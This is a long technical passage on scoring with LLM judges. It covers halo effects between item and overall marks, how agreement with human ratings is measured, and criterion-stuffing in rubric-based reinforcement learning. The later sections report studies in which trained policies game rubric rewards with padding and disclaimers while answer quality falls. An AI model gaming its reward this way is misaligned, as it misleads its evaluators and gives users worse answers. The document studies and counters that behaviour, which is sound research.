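Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, however. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in Autorubric, and in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* they compared this with reading the whole rubric in one call. They ran three inexpensive current models on nine sets of human-labelled data, which made 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed clearly in only four:

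| Judge and data | Change in accuracy with one call for the whole rubric |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, long answers to questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, assistant replies | −4.5 points |

Both gains are on the same set of essays, ELLIPSE, and remain statistically significant after correcting for 27 comparisons. Luna marked these essays 1.28 levels too low on average with separate calls, and 1.05 levels too low when it saw the whole rubric. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. One possible explanation is that reading the criteria together pulled the scores towards a common level, which helped where Luna had been too harsh and hurt where it had been about right. If so, halo would have improved average accuracy by accident.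 The experiment didn't measure halo, so this is a guess.

Scoring the criteria together changed individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of items when it saw the whole rubric, although 13.8% changed when it repeated a sample of the same whole-rubric requests. The extra changes had little net effect on accuracy.

Accuracy on ordinary data may understate the harm from halo. If good qualities usually occur together, a judge that guesses one from another will usually be right. It will be wrong about responses whose qualities conflict, such as note A, which a hybrid rubric is supposed to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch included such conflicts in their set of 100 synthetic conversations, such as replies that are factually wrong but sound natural. That makes it harder for a judge to do well by forming one general impression.

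### A test with one bad sentence

A developer can measure leakage between scores by making one quality of a response worse and checking whether the other scores change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar design. It has a model rate one attribute of something, then rate that attribute again after a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute is added.

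Note D suits the test because it meets all four items and most of its warmth comes from one sentence: "He's the only man who ever beat me at chess and then apologised for it." The developer replaces this with "He still has my drill, so tell me when I can come and get it." Both sentences have 15 words. The edited note still names the death, offers dinner on Thursday and contains no stock phrases. Its overall mark should fall, but its item verdicts should stay the same.

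One note isn't enough, so she does the same to 100 notes that meet every item, and has the judge score both versions with everything in one call and then with separate calls. These results are invented:

| | One call: original | One call: colder | Separate calls: original | Separate calls: colder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the loss | 97% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Offers specific help | 92% | 78% | 91% | 88% |
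| No stock phrases | 88% | 76% | 87% | 85% |
| Overall mark | 8.1 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

A program checks the word limit, so that item's score can't change. When one call scores the items and overall quality together, the pass rates for the other three items fall by 3, 14 and 12 percentage points. With the rubric's weights, the average item score falls by (3 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.14 + 2 × 0.12)/10 = 0.075, although nothing that the items measure has changed. With separate calls, it falls by 0.016. The cold sentence lowers the overall mark by about the same amount in both set-ups, but it distorts the item scores mainly when one call scores everything.

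The test needs two controls. First, the judge should also score a version in which the same sentence is paraphrased harmlessly, because verdicts change somewhat whenever the text or the run changes. With 100 notes, a fall of 3 points could easily be noise. Second, someone should check that the edit left the other qualities unchanged, as Nisbett and Wilson did by turning off the sound. For example, after a request for the drill, dinner on Thursday might read as a chance to collect it. If people also pass fewer of the colder notes on help, part of the fall comes from reading the notes correctly, not from the halo effect.

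To test for carryover, the developer asks the judge for an overall mark alone, then asks again on the same text after the judge has scored the items. If A rises from 4 to 7 and B falls from 9 to 8, each mark has moved halfway towards its item score, so $\lambda=0.5$. This is twice the amount needed to put A ahead on the combined score.

That shift could still be a sensible correction, since scoring the items may have drawn the judge's attention to B's missing offer of help. To rule this out, the developer can put a false verdict in the prompt, for example that D offers no help. If D's overall mark then falls from 8 to 6.5, the judge is relying on the verdict rather than the note.

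### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to ask for the overall mark first, since it can't depend on item scores the judge hasn't written yet. But the judge then sees its overall mark while scoring the items, so the mark is more likely to influence those scores. If the judge reasons before answering, it may also go through the items in its reasoning, in which case the order of the final scores may make little difference.

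| Set-up | Calls per response, with four items | What the judge's earlier scores can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| One call, items first | 1 | The overall mark, and later items |
| One call, overall mark first | 1 | Every item |
| One call for the items, one for the overall mark | 2 | Later items |
| One call for each score | 5 | Nothing |

Weng and colleagues score the items in one call and overall quality in another, which is enough to keep the overall mark separate from the items. Using a separate call for each item also keeps the items separate from each other. With either arrangement, the judge can still form an impression of the whole note while checking a single item, which may be why Sunkavalli's separate calls halved the halo effect but did not remove it.

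*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that scoring each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the judge. Most of the cost came from the text the judges wrote, and they had to write about each criterion either way. Providers also charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. The experimenters put the criterion before the response, so nearly every call to Luna incurred the full charge for the response. Putting the response first might have reduced the cost further.

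Using a different model for the overall mark also keeps the two scores separate, and could help if the models have different biases. But current judges share many biases, and a second model won't correct the first if both, for example, mistake a polished tone for warmth. The same study included Jev, a model that returns only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong on graded criteria, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

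Changing the judge also changes how harsh the scoring is. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest judge scored the same essays an average of 219 points out of 1,000 lower than the most lenient judge did. This difference is harmless in GRPO if one model gives all the overall marks, but it matters when scores are compared with a pass mark.

Another option is to ask the judge for evidence. Autorubric makes the judge give a short reason for every verdict, and a developer could also require an exact quotation. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the response, so the judge couldn't pass B on help without pointing to some words in the note. To fail the note on "no stock phrases", the judge would have to quote an offending phrase. A judge swayed by a good impression could still quote "I'm thinking of you" as an offer of help, but a person would see the mistake quickly. Quotations make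 the judge write more, which is the expensive part of grading, and none of these experiments tested whether they reduce halo. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' numerical test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier evaluation reduced the total effect.

### The case for scoring items first

Some designers want carryover from the items to the overall mark because it lets the judge use what it learned by checking them. A judge that has checked whether a response offers help will notice if the offer is missing, and a teacher who goes through an essay point by point may grade it more fairly than one who relies on a first impression.

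The evidence for this is indirect. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges without criteria missed many flaws, and WildBench's overall scores agreed slightly better with human rankings when the judge had a checklist. But in both cases the judge only read the criteria and did not score them first. The gains on learners' essays show that seeing the criteria together can help with severity, but those gains were in scores for separate qualities, not an overall mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores improved calibration when individual ratings were noisy. A good judge's item verdicts are more like those useful earlier scores than like random numbers.

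A direct test would collect overall marks for the same responses in three ways: from a judge that sees no checklist, from one that reads it, and from one that scores it first. The developer would compare each set of marks with human judgments, then add each set to the same item scores and compare the totals. The two comparisons could favour different methods. Scoring the items first might produce the most accurate overall mark but the worst total, because a mark that follows the item scores closely also repeats their errors. This method therefore makes most sense when the overall mark is the final score, as in implicit aggregation. The case for getting the overall mark in a separate call is stronger when that mark is added to the item score.

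## Do hybrids agree with human judges better than their parts do?

A separate call for the overall mark is worth making only if the combined score matches human judgment better than either part does alone. A developer can measure that match by counting how often a scorer picks the response that people prefer, checking how closely its scores follow people's ratings, or seeing whether it ranks whole models in the same order as people do.

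A hybrid can improve agreement with human judges on one measure but not on another. Suppose readers rate notes A, B and D at 4, 9 and 8 out of 10, and the judge's overall marks match those ratings. The item scores, also out of 10, are 10, 7 and 10, so they miss the readers' ratings by 3.3 points on average. Averaging the items and the overall mark gives 7, 8 and 9, which halves the error and puts both of the better notes above A. But the hybrid still ranks D first, while readers prefer B. The overall mark alone would beat the hybrid here, because the items only add error.

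Ranking models is easier than ranking responses because errors on individual responses average out. Suppose one model's responses are always 0.3 points better than another's, and the judge's error on each response has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the judge scores the better model's response higher on only 54% of prompts. But over 1,000 prompts, it gives that model the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't reduce a bias towards one model's style.

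### What each part adds

Weng and colleagues tested their hybrid reward on RewardBench v2, a benchmark where a scorer must rank good responses above worse ones. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the score rose from 66.3 for a plain judge to 78.1 for the hybrid. With the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it rose from 80.0 to 85.1. The gains on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, were 6.8 and 3.6 points.

These gains don't show what an overall mark adds to a checklist. The plain judge gave only an overall mark, so the comparison shows what the items and code checks add to that mark. To separate the contributions, Weng and colleagues also scored the benchmark with parts of the reward left out:

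| What the score includes | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 66.3 | 80.0 |
| Overall mark and code checks | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| Items | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Items and code checks | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| Items and overall mark | 76.5 | 84.7 |
| All three | 78.1 | 85.1 |

Adding the overall mark to the items raised the score by 4.3 points with the older judge and 7.7 with the newer one. The items alone did better than the overall mark with the older judge but worse with the newer one, and the combination beat the better part by more than 4 points with both judges. It also beat both parts in each of the six categories that make up the score.

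Some of this gain may come from averaging two readings. Suppose the better of two responses gets the higher mark 80% of the time. In a simple model with random errors, averaging two such marks raises this to 88% if their errors are independent, and to 83% if half of the error variance is common to both. The ablations don't include an average of two overall marks, which would show whether the second reading needs a checklist. The checklist items also bring in knowledge from GPT-5, which wrote them and is probably stronger than either judge.

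The code checks added only 0.4 to 2.0 points on average, but they had a large effect on prompts with limits that a program can check. Weng and colleagues scored 16 responses to each of 100 such prompts, repeating the scoring ten times. The top-ranked response met all the checkable limits in 48.0% of cases without code checks and 69.5% with them.

RewardBench v2 only partly reflects human preference. In some of its categories, such as mathematics, factual accuracy and precise instructions, the better response is the correct one, even if readers would prefer another. A scorer can therefore improve on the benchmark by getting better at finding wrong answers, without getting better at telling a moving condolence note from a cold one.

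### A better ranking, but a similar policy

In training, the overall mark added much less. Weng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small and fairly old model, on several versions of the reward. Its average score on two tests of instruction following and one of writing was 40.3 before training. The average rose to 47.2 with the items alone, 47.8 with the items and the overall mark, and 49.9 with the code checks as well. With only one training run per reward, the 0.6-point gain from the overall mark is too small to mean much. The effect is probably small partly because the mark's weight falls to zero by the end of training.

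With the newer judge, the overall mark alone ranked responses better than the items did, scoring 80.0 against 77.0 on RewardBench v2. But it was a worse reward for training. A policy trained on the overall mark gained only 2.8 points on the writing test, while one trained on the items gained 7.5. Skywork, a ready-made reward model, scored higher than either part on RewardBench v2, at 84.1. Training on it raised the average only to 44.2, because the policy improved at writing but got slightly worse on one of the instruction tests.

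The study's only human judgments come from a small check on 150 prompts. Three non-expert annotators compared responses from the policy before and after training with the full reward. The majority preferred the trained policy on 76 prompts and the untrained one on 13, and the other 61 counted as ties. Four LLM judges also favoured the trained policy, with fewer ties. These results suggest that the training helped, but the check didn't compare the hybrid with its parts.

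### One score or several

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue against complicated scoring in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They compared ways of using LLM judges on four sets of expert-graded work and measured how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale. They recommend a single rubric as the default, with the judge reading the whole rubric and returning one score.

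Their main result, that this method cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing different models that all used the method. On a set of possibly harmful responses, for example, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% and Prometheus 1 had an error of 34.6%, both with a single rubric. GPT-4.1 was therefore the better grader, but the comparison doesn't show that one score is better than several.

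The comparisons within each judge do address that question. Each cell in this table gives the error with one score, then the error with separate scores. All five judges are now old models.

| Judge | Student essays | Harmful responses | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
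| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

A single score did better than separate scores in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The difference was small for GPT-4.1 on essays and very large for every judge on harmful responses. The three exceptions are all on the biology answers, where the cheaper judges did better with separate scores. There are only 48 biology answers, so most of the differences in that column could be chance, but Haiku's improvement of nearly 11 points is harder to attribute to chance.

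Splitting the score for the essays and harmful responses also involved rewriting the rubric. A language model turned it into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and an algorithm then chose the weights that worked best on 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that this procedure fitted the synthetic examples too closely. For the biology answers and DNA-ordering tasks, the judge simply gave a yes/no verdict on each listed item, and a program added up the verdicts.

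The way the experts scored may also have favoured a single score. The essay graders had given each essay one overall score, using the rubric later given to the judge. For the harmful responses, three people each judged whether the response did what a harmful request asked, and the reference score was the sum of their judgments. If a response includes working instructions for a crime, people will probably call it harmful whatever else it says, but a weighted sum of nine sub-criteria could still put it in the middle of the scale.

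Dev and colleagues did not combine the separate scores with an overall score, so their results show that a checklist can be a poor substitute for an overall judgment, but not that using both together would work poorly.

### Rearranging the same verdicts

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian and colleagues kept the item verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them. The simplest method was a weighted sum, in which a language model weighted each item by its importance. The other methods combined the items in groups, used Shen and colleagues' whitened weights, or did both.

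The weighted sum picked the preferred response in 73.2% of pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and 73.0% with Llama 3.1 405B. The alternatives scored between 1.7 points lower and 0.3 points higher, and none beat the weighted sum with both judges.

This is compatible with the gains that Weng and colleagues found. If a judge's item verdicts contain no information about warmth, reweighting them cannot recover it. An overall mark comes from another reading of the response, so it can add information that the items lack.

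A different experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that extra context can also improve verdicts on individual items. They edited correct responses to violate certain criteria, then asked judges to identify exactly those violations. Showing the judge the broader heading above each criterion raised its success rate in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Using the headings to decide which criteria to check lowered the rate in all six, because a judge that wrongly ruled out a heading missed every violation under it.

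### Judges that agree with each other

*Prosa* instead measures whether three LLM judges rank 16 models in the same order. The judges scored responses to 1,000 real conversations in two ways. In one, they read a checklist and gave each response a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, they gave a yes/no verdict on every item of the same checklist.

| Scoring method | Models with the same rank, for the two judges that differed most | Average rank correlation between judges |
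|---|---|---|
| One score, guided by the checklist | 7 of 16 | 0.986 |
| Yes/no items | 14 of 16 | 0.998 |
| Yes/no items after filtering | 16 of 16 | 1.000 |

The correlation was already high with single scores, so the judges mostly disagreed about the order of models that ranked close together. For example, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. With filtered yes/no items, all three chose GPT-5.2.

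The 14 matching ranks before filtering are better evidence than the perfect agreement in the last row that yes/no verdicts depend less on the choice of judge. The filters removed 34.9% of the items, based partly on how the same judges had scored the same 16 models. For instance, they dropped an item if the two best models failed it and the worst model passed it.

Judges can also agree with each other and all be wrong. Three judges that scored responses only by counting words would produce identical rankings. In *Prosa*, all three judges used items that GPT-5.2 wrote with sample responses as a guide, including one of its own. If the items favoured GPT-5.2's way of answering, all three judges' scores would share that bias. The experiment can't rule this out because it has no human ratings to compare with the rankings. It shows that items can make scores more consistent, but not that people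 would agree with those scores.

### Learning the combination from people

None of these methods bases its combination on how people weigh one quality against another. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the combination from human ratings. Its rubric for conversations with a technical-support assistant has eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction. Each question has a few possible answers, usually scores from 1 to 4.

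An LLM judge answers each question in a separate call, and the program records the probability it gives to every possible answer. A judge might put 60% on a 3 for conciseness and 30% on a 4, for example. A small neural network then takes the probabilities for all nine questions and predicts how a particular person would rate the conversation overall:

$$\hat{y}_a=\sum_{y=1}^{4} y\,\hat{p}_a(y\mid T)\qquad\text{with}\quad \hat{p}_a(\cdot\mid T)=f_a(p_0,p_1,\dots,p_8)$$

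Here $T$ is the conversation, $p_0$ holds the judge's probabilities for the overall question, and $p_1$ to $p_8$ hold its probabilities for the other eight. The network for person $a$ is $f_a$, and $\hat{p}_a(y\mid T)$ is its estimate of the probability that this person gives score $y$. If the estimates for scores 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the predicted rating is 2.9.

Each weight in the network is the sum of a part shared by all raters and a part specific to one rater. This lets the network learn that one rater rarely gives a 4 and that another cares most about citations. A fixed $\alpha$ can't do this, because no single weight will match both a reader of condolence notes who values practical help and one who values warmth. The network can also learn how qualities interact, for example that an offer of help counts for little if the note doesn't mention the death. This partly answers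 Sadler's objection to adding up criteria.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of ratings from 24 annotators, who scored 250 synthetic conversations. They first trained it to predict the answers to all nine questions, then focused the training on the overall one. For the final test, annotators talked to live assistants and rated their own conversations.

When the network was given only the judge's answer to the overall question, its predictions improved significantly but remained poor. Adding the answers to the other eight questions brought the typical error below 0.5 points on the four-point scale, about half that of the raw overall score. This is direct evidence that items can bring an overall judgment closer to human ratings. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is obsolete, and a stronger judge might gain less.

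The result also suggests why the alternatives Qian and colleagues tried helped so little. None of them used human ratings to set the weights. The network did, but a developer has to collect those ratings and would probably need new ones after changing the rubric. A neural network is also harder to explain than a weighted sum, and one trained on technical support conversations can't be expected to predict how people weigh the qualities of a condolence note.

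### Why the results differ

Items seem to help weak judges more than strong ones. When Weng and colleagues added items to the overall mark, the older judge gained 10.2 points and the newer one 4.7. The pattern was similar for the biology answers, where only the cheaper judges did better with separate scores. But on the student essays, splitting the rubric hurt most of the cheaper judges more than it hurt GPT-4.1. The items may explain this difference, since experts wrote the biology items and a language model wrote the essay criteria.

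Qian and colleagues give more evidence that item quality matters. They measured how often the same judge picked the preferred response without criteria, with items a model wrote in one attempt, and with items refined by their method.

| Benchmark | No criteria | Items from one attempt | Refined items |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
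| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench v2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench v2, focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

With checklist items written in one attempt, the judge did worse than with no criteria on three benchmarks and better on the other three. With the refined items, it did better on all six. Whether a checklist beats an overall judgment can therefore depend on how much work went into the checklist. It also depends on the task. On RewardBench, even the unrefined items helped with hard chat prompts but hurt on ordinary ones, where the judge was already right 87% of the time.

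To find out whether a hybrid suits her own task, a developer needs many human judgments of her own responses. Suppose the hybrid picks the response people preferred 4 points more often than the items alone do, and exactly one of the two scorers is right on 20% of pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. She would need about 500 pairs to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

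Her readers should rate each condolence note without seeing the checklist, as a bereaved friend would read it. Otherwise, the checklist items could influence their ratings and make the checklist seem to agree with people better than it does.

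## Does holistic judgment stop a model from stuffing its answers to match the criteria?

A score that agrees with people on a fixed set of responses may become less reliable in training, because the policy keeps writing new responses and repeating whatever raises its reward. A common result is criterion-stuffing, where the policy adds material that satisfies the criteria without improving the response.

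Suppose the designer replaces the four condolence items with 20, worth one point each. They include mentioning the father, offering help, acknowledging that grief takes time, reminding the friend to eat and sleep, and naming a bereavement helpline. A warm 60-word note meets 8 of them and scores 0.40. A 500-word letter that works through the list meets 18 and scores 0.90. All the verdicts can be correct, yet few grieving people would prefer the letter. It contains everything essential but adds so much else that the essentials are hard to find, whereas note C never mentioned the death and made up the points with easy items.

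A judge who reads the whole letter can notice this, but that helps in training only if the judge's mark changes the reward enough to stop the policy from writing such letters.

### Better scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, using an ordinary weighted checklist as the reward. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was strong, and its verdicts on individual criteria matched the majority verdict of three frontier models 92% of the time.

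The same three frontier models then compared responses from before and after training on 500 prompts. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, the two methods picked the same winner on only 27.8% of prompts. The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

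| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for the rubric-free judges may account for part of the reversal. The judges were told to count false claims and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it biases the comparison against stuffed responses.

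Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics explains the decline. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

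Average response length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As responses to a prompt met more presence criteria, they also contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion that were incorrect barely changed. The trained model therefore seems to make more mistakes mainly because it says more. These are correlations from a single training run, so they don't prove that the presence criteria caused the decline.

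The imbalance is hard to fix by writing more criteria, because a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might become bloated, misleading or irrelevant. The main attraction of holistic judgment is that it can penalise faults nobody anticipated.

### What a better item judge can and can't fix

Stuffing is separate from errors in the item verdicts, although both raise the reward without raising quality. To measure the errors, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three frontier models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common was giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, and the next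 was accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic.

The stronger judge cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with its untrained version. A perfectly accurate judge would still give the stuffed condolence letter 0.90, because the letter does meet 18 items.

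Benchmarks scored item by item can also miss the problem. With the stronger judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 during training. But on HealthBench prompts, excluding ties, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time, while judges with it preferred the trained model 68% of the time. The reversal was milder on these prompts, and responses also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

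Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample some responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the frontier models' item scores peaked. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. The measure can therefore help detect a weak judge, but it did not detect stuffing.

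### Keeping the criteria and changing the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* most directly tests whether the sum itself causes the problem. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with different ways of combining the criteria, running each three times. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. None of the training rewards used this second set.

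| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Item sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Item sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Grouped items, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric groups | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

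Training on the sum of item scores lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Replacing the sum with one overall score from a judge that had read the same list recovered 10.7 of those points. Requiring grouped items to be met together recovered 8.9 with the same criteria. Neither change reduced coverage, so the models didn't improve by ignoring the list.

The fourth column shows that length alone doesn't explain the collapse. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points. The policy trained on one mark wrote nearly as much as the one trained on the item sum, and its answers were much more appropriate. All the rewards in the table also included a penalty for responses over 4,096 tokens, which didn't prevent the collapse on its own.

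One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the item sum answered in 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a referral shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy answered in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

With the larger Qwen3-8B, one mark recovered more than half of the loss in appropriateness. The score was 62.5 before training. After training, it was 29.5 with the item sum, 47.6 with one mark and 45.8 with ProRubric.

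Holistic judgment reduced the damage in medicine but didn't prevent it. The untrained model is an imperfect target, because it scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed criteria required. But comparisons made without a rubric also leave doubt about whether the best trained policies improved on it. The experimenters showed two judge models each pair of answers in both orders and counted only consistent preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the item-sum policy in 65.7% of these decisions and over the ProRubric policy in 33.1%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 93.6% and 80.2%.

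The measured damage also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the appropriateness scores in the table, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect). A judge from the same model family as the training judge recorded a fall of only 8.2 points under the item sum, so a developer who tested the policy with such a judge would have missed most of the problem.

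When GPT-5.6 Luna scored appropriateness instead, all the alternatives still beat the item sum, by about 6 to 8 points. But the grouped items in their original wording came first, and ProRubric scored below both the grouped items and the single mark. The evidence that replacing the sum helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

### Science, dialogue and writing

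The same study repeated the comparison in three other domains, where physicians' criteria don't apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each response on four general criteria: whether it answered the main request before adding anything else, suited the user's situation, left out repetition and unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. All but one of the scores for trained models are averages over three runs.

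| Domain | Untrained | Item sum | One mark | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | 21.1 | not tested | 34.4 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 48.5 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | 54.9 | 66.0 (one run) | 63.2 |

In dialogue, replacing the sum with one mark recovered most of the loss. In science, it recovered only 1.8 of the 11.2 points lost, and in one of the three runs it recovered just half a point. Grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one in ProRubric's style didn't do much better. Doing both recovered 7.5 points.

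This may be because science rubrics have different requirements. A typical criterion requires a derivation, so naming a relevant concept doesn't satisfy it. When the experimenters added the names of relevant concepts to science answers, the item sum stayed the same in 195 of 300 cases. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised it by 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. The science policy could therefore stuff its answers with real content, which is harder for a judge to recognise as padding. The experimenters also suggest that a list of demanding technical criteria gives the judge too much to weigh at once.

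Judges also disagree about whether such stuffing is bad. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the item-sum science policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of its consistent decisions. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for redundancy, at most 1% of the trained policy's answers that it had preferred passed, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers. A judge can detect padding when asked about it and still prefer the padded answer overall. If such a judge supplied the holistic mark in training, the mark would do little to discourage padding.

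Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where good answers survey a scholarly topic, the item-sum policy scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out minor ones.

Writing is the clearest exception, because training on the plain item sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points. Both rubric-free judges also preferred the trained policy in nearly every consistent decision. The experimenters can't explain this. When they added the same amount of material either within the text or at the end, its position made little difference to the reward. That counts against the idea that writing differs because its policies work new material into the text, while medical policies attach it at the end. The untrained model had more room to improve in writing than elsewhere, which may be part of the reason. Changing the aggregation still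 helped in writing, where the policy trained with one mark scored 66.0 and the item-sum policy with the same random seed scored 58.4.

The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria with graded weights, and the others had about 27 to 32. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

### Adding a holistic score instead

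All these alternatives replace the item sum or change what it adds up. Many hybrids instead keep the sum and add an overall mark, so an answer still gets points for each item it meets but may lose points on the overall mark.

With 20 equal items, meeting one more raises the item score by 0.05. Suppose the sentence that meets it lowers the overall mark by $\delta$ on a 0–1 scale. In Weng and colleagues' formula, adding the sentence still pays whenever

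$$0.05>\alpha\,\delta$$

At $\alpha=1$, adding the sentence lowers the total reward only if the overall mark falls by more than half a point out of ten. A judge that gives only whole-number marks may not lower its mark for one extra sentence, so the policy can keep adding sentences until the mark drops. The stuffed letter scores 0.50 more than the short note on the items, so its overall mark would have to be more than five points lower for the note to receive the higher total reward.

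The figures from Mahmoud and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how heavy an overall mark would need to be. Training raised the share of rubric weight that responses met from 0.292 to 0.427, a gain of 0.135. It lowered overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89 on the seven-point scale, which is a fall of 0.17 if 1 counts as 0 and 7 counts as 1. The combined score would favour the untrained model only if

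$$\alpha>\frac{0.135}{0.17}\approx 0.79$$

On Weng and colleagues' schedule, $\alpha$ would fall below 0.79 after about 170 of the 800 steps, so the stuffed responses would earn the higher reward for most of the run. But this calculation uses marks from frontier judges, and a cheaper training judge might penalise stuffing less. A policy trained on the combined reward from the start would also have written different responses.

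The appendix to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a direct test of adding one broad criterion to every medical checklist. The criterion is whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Its weight was between a sixth and a third of the new total, depending on the prompt.

| Aggregation | Appropriateness without the added item | With it |
|---|---|---|
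| Item sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric groups | 36.8 | 43.1 |

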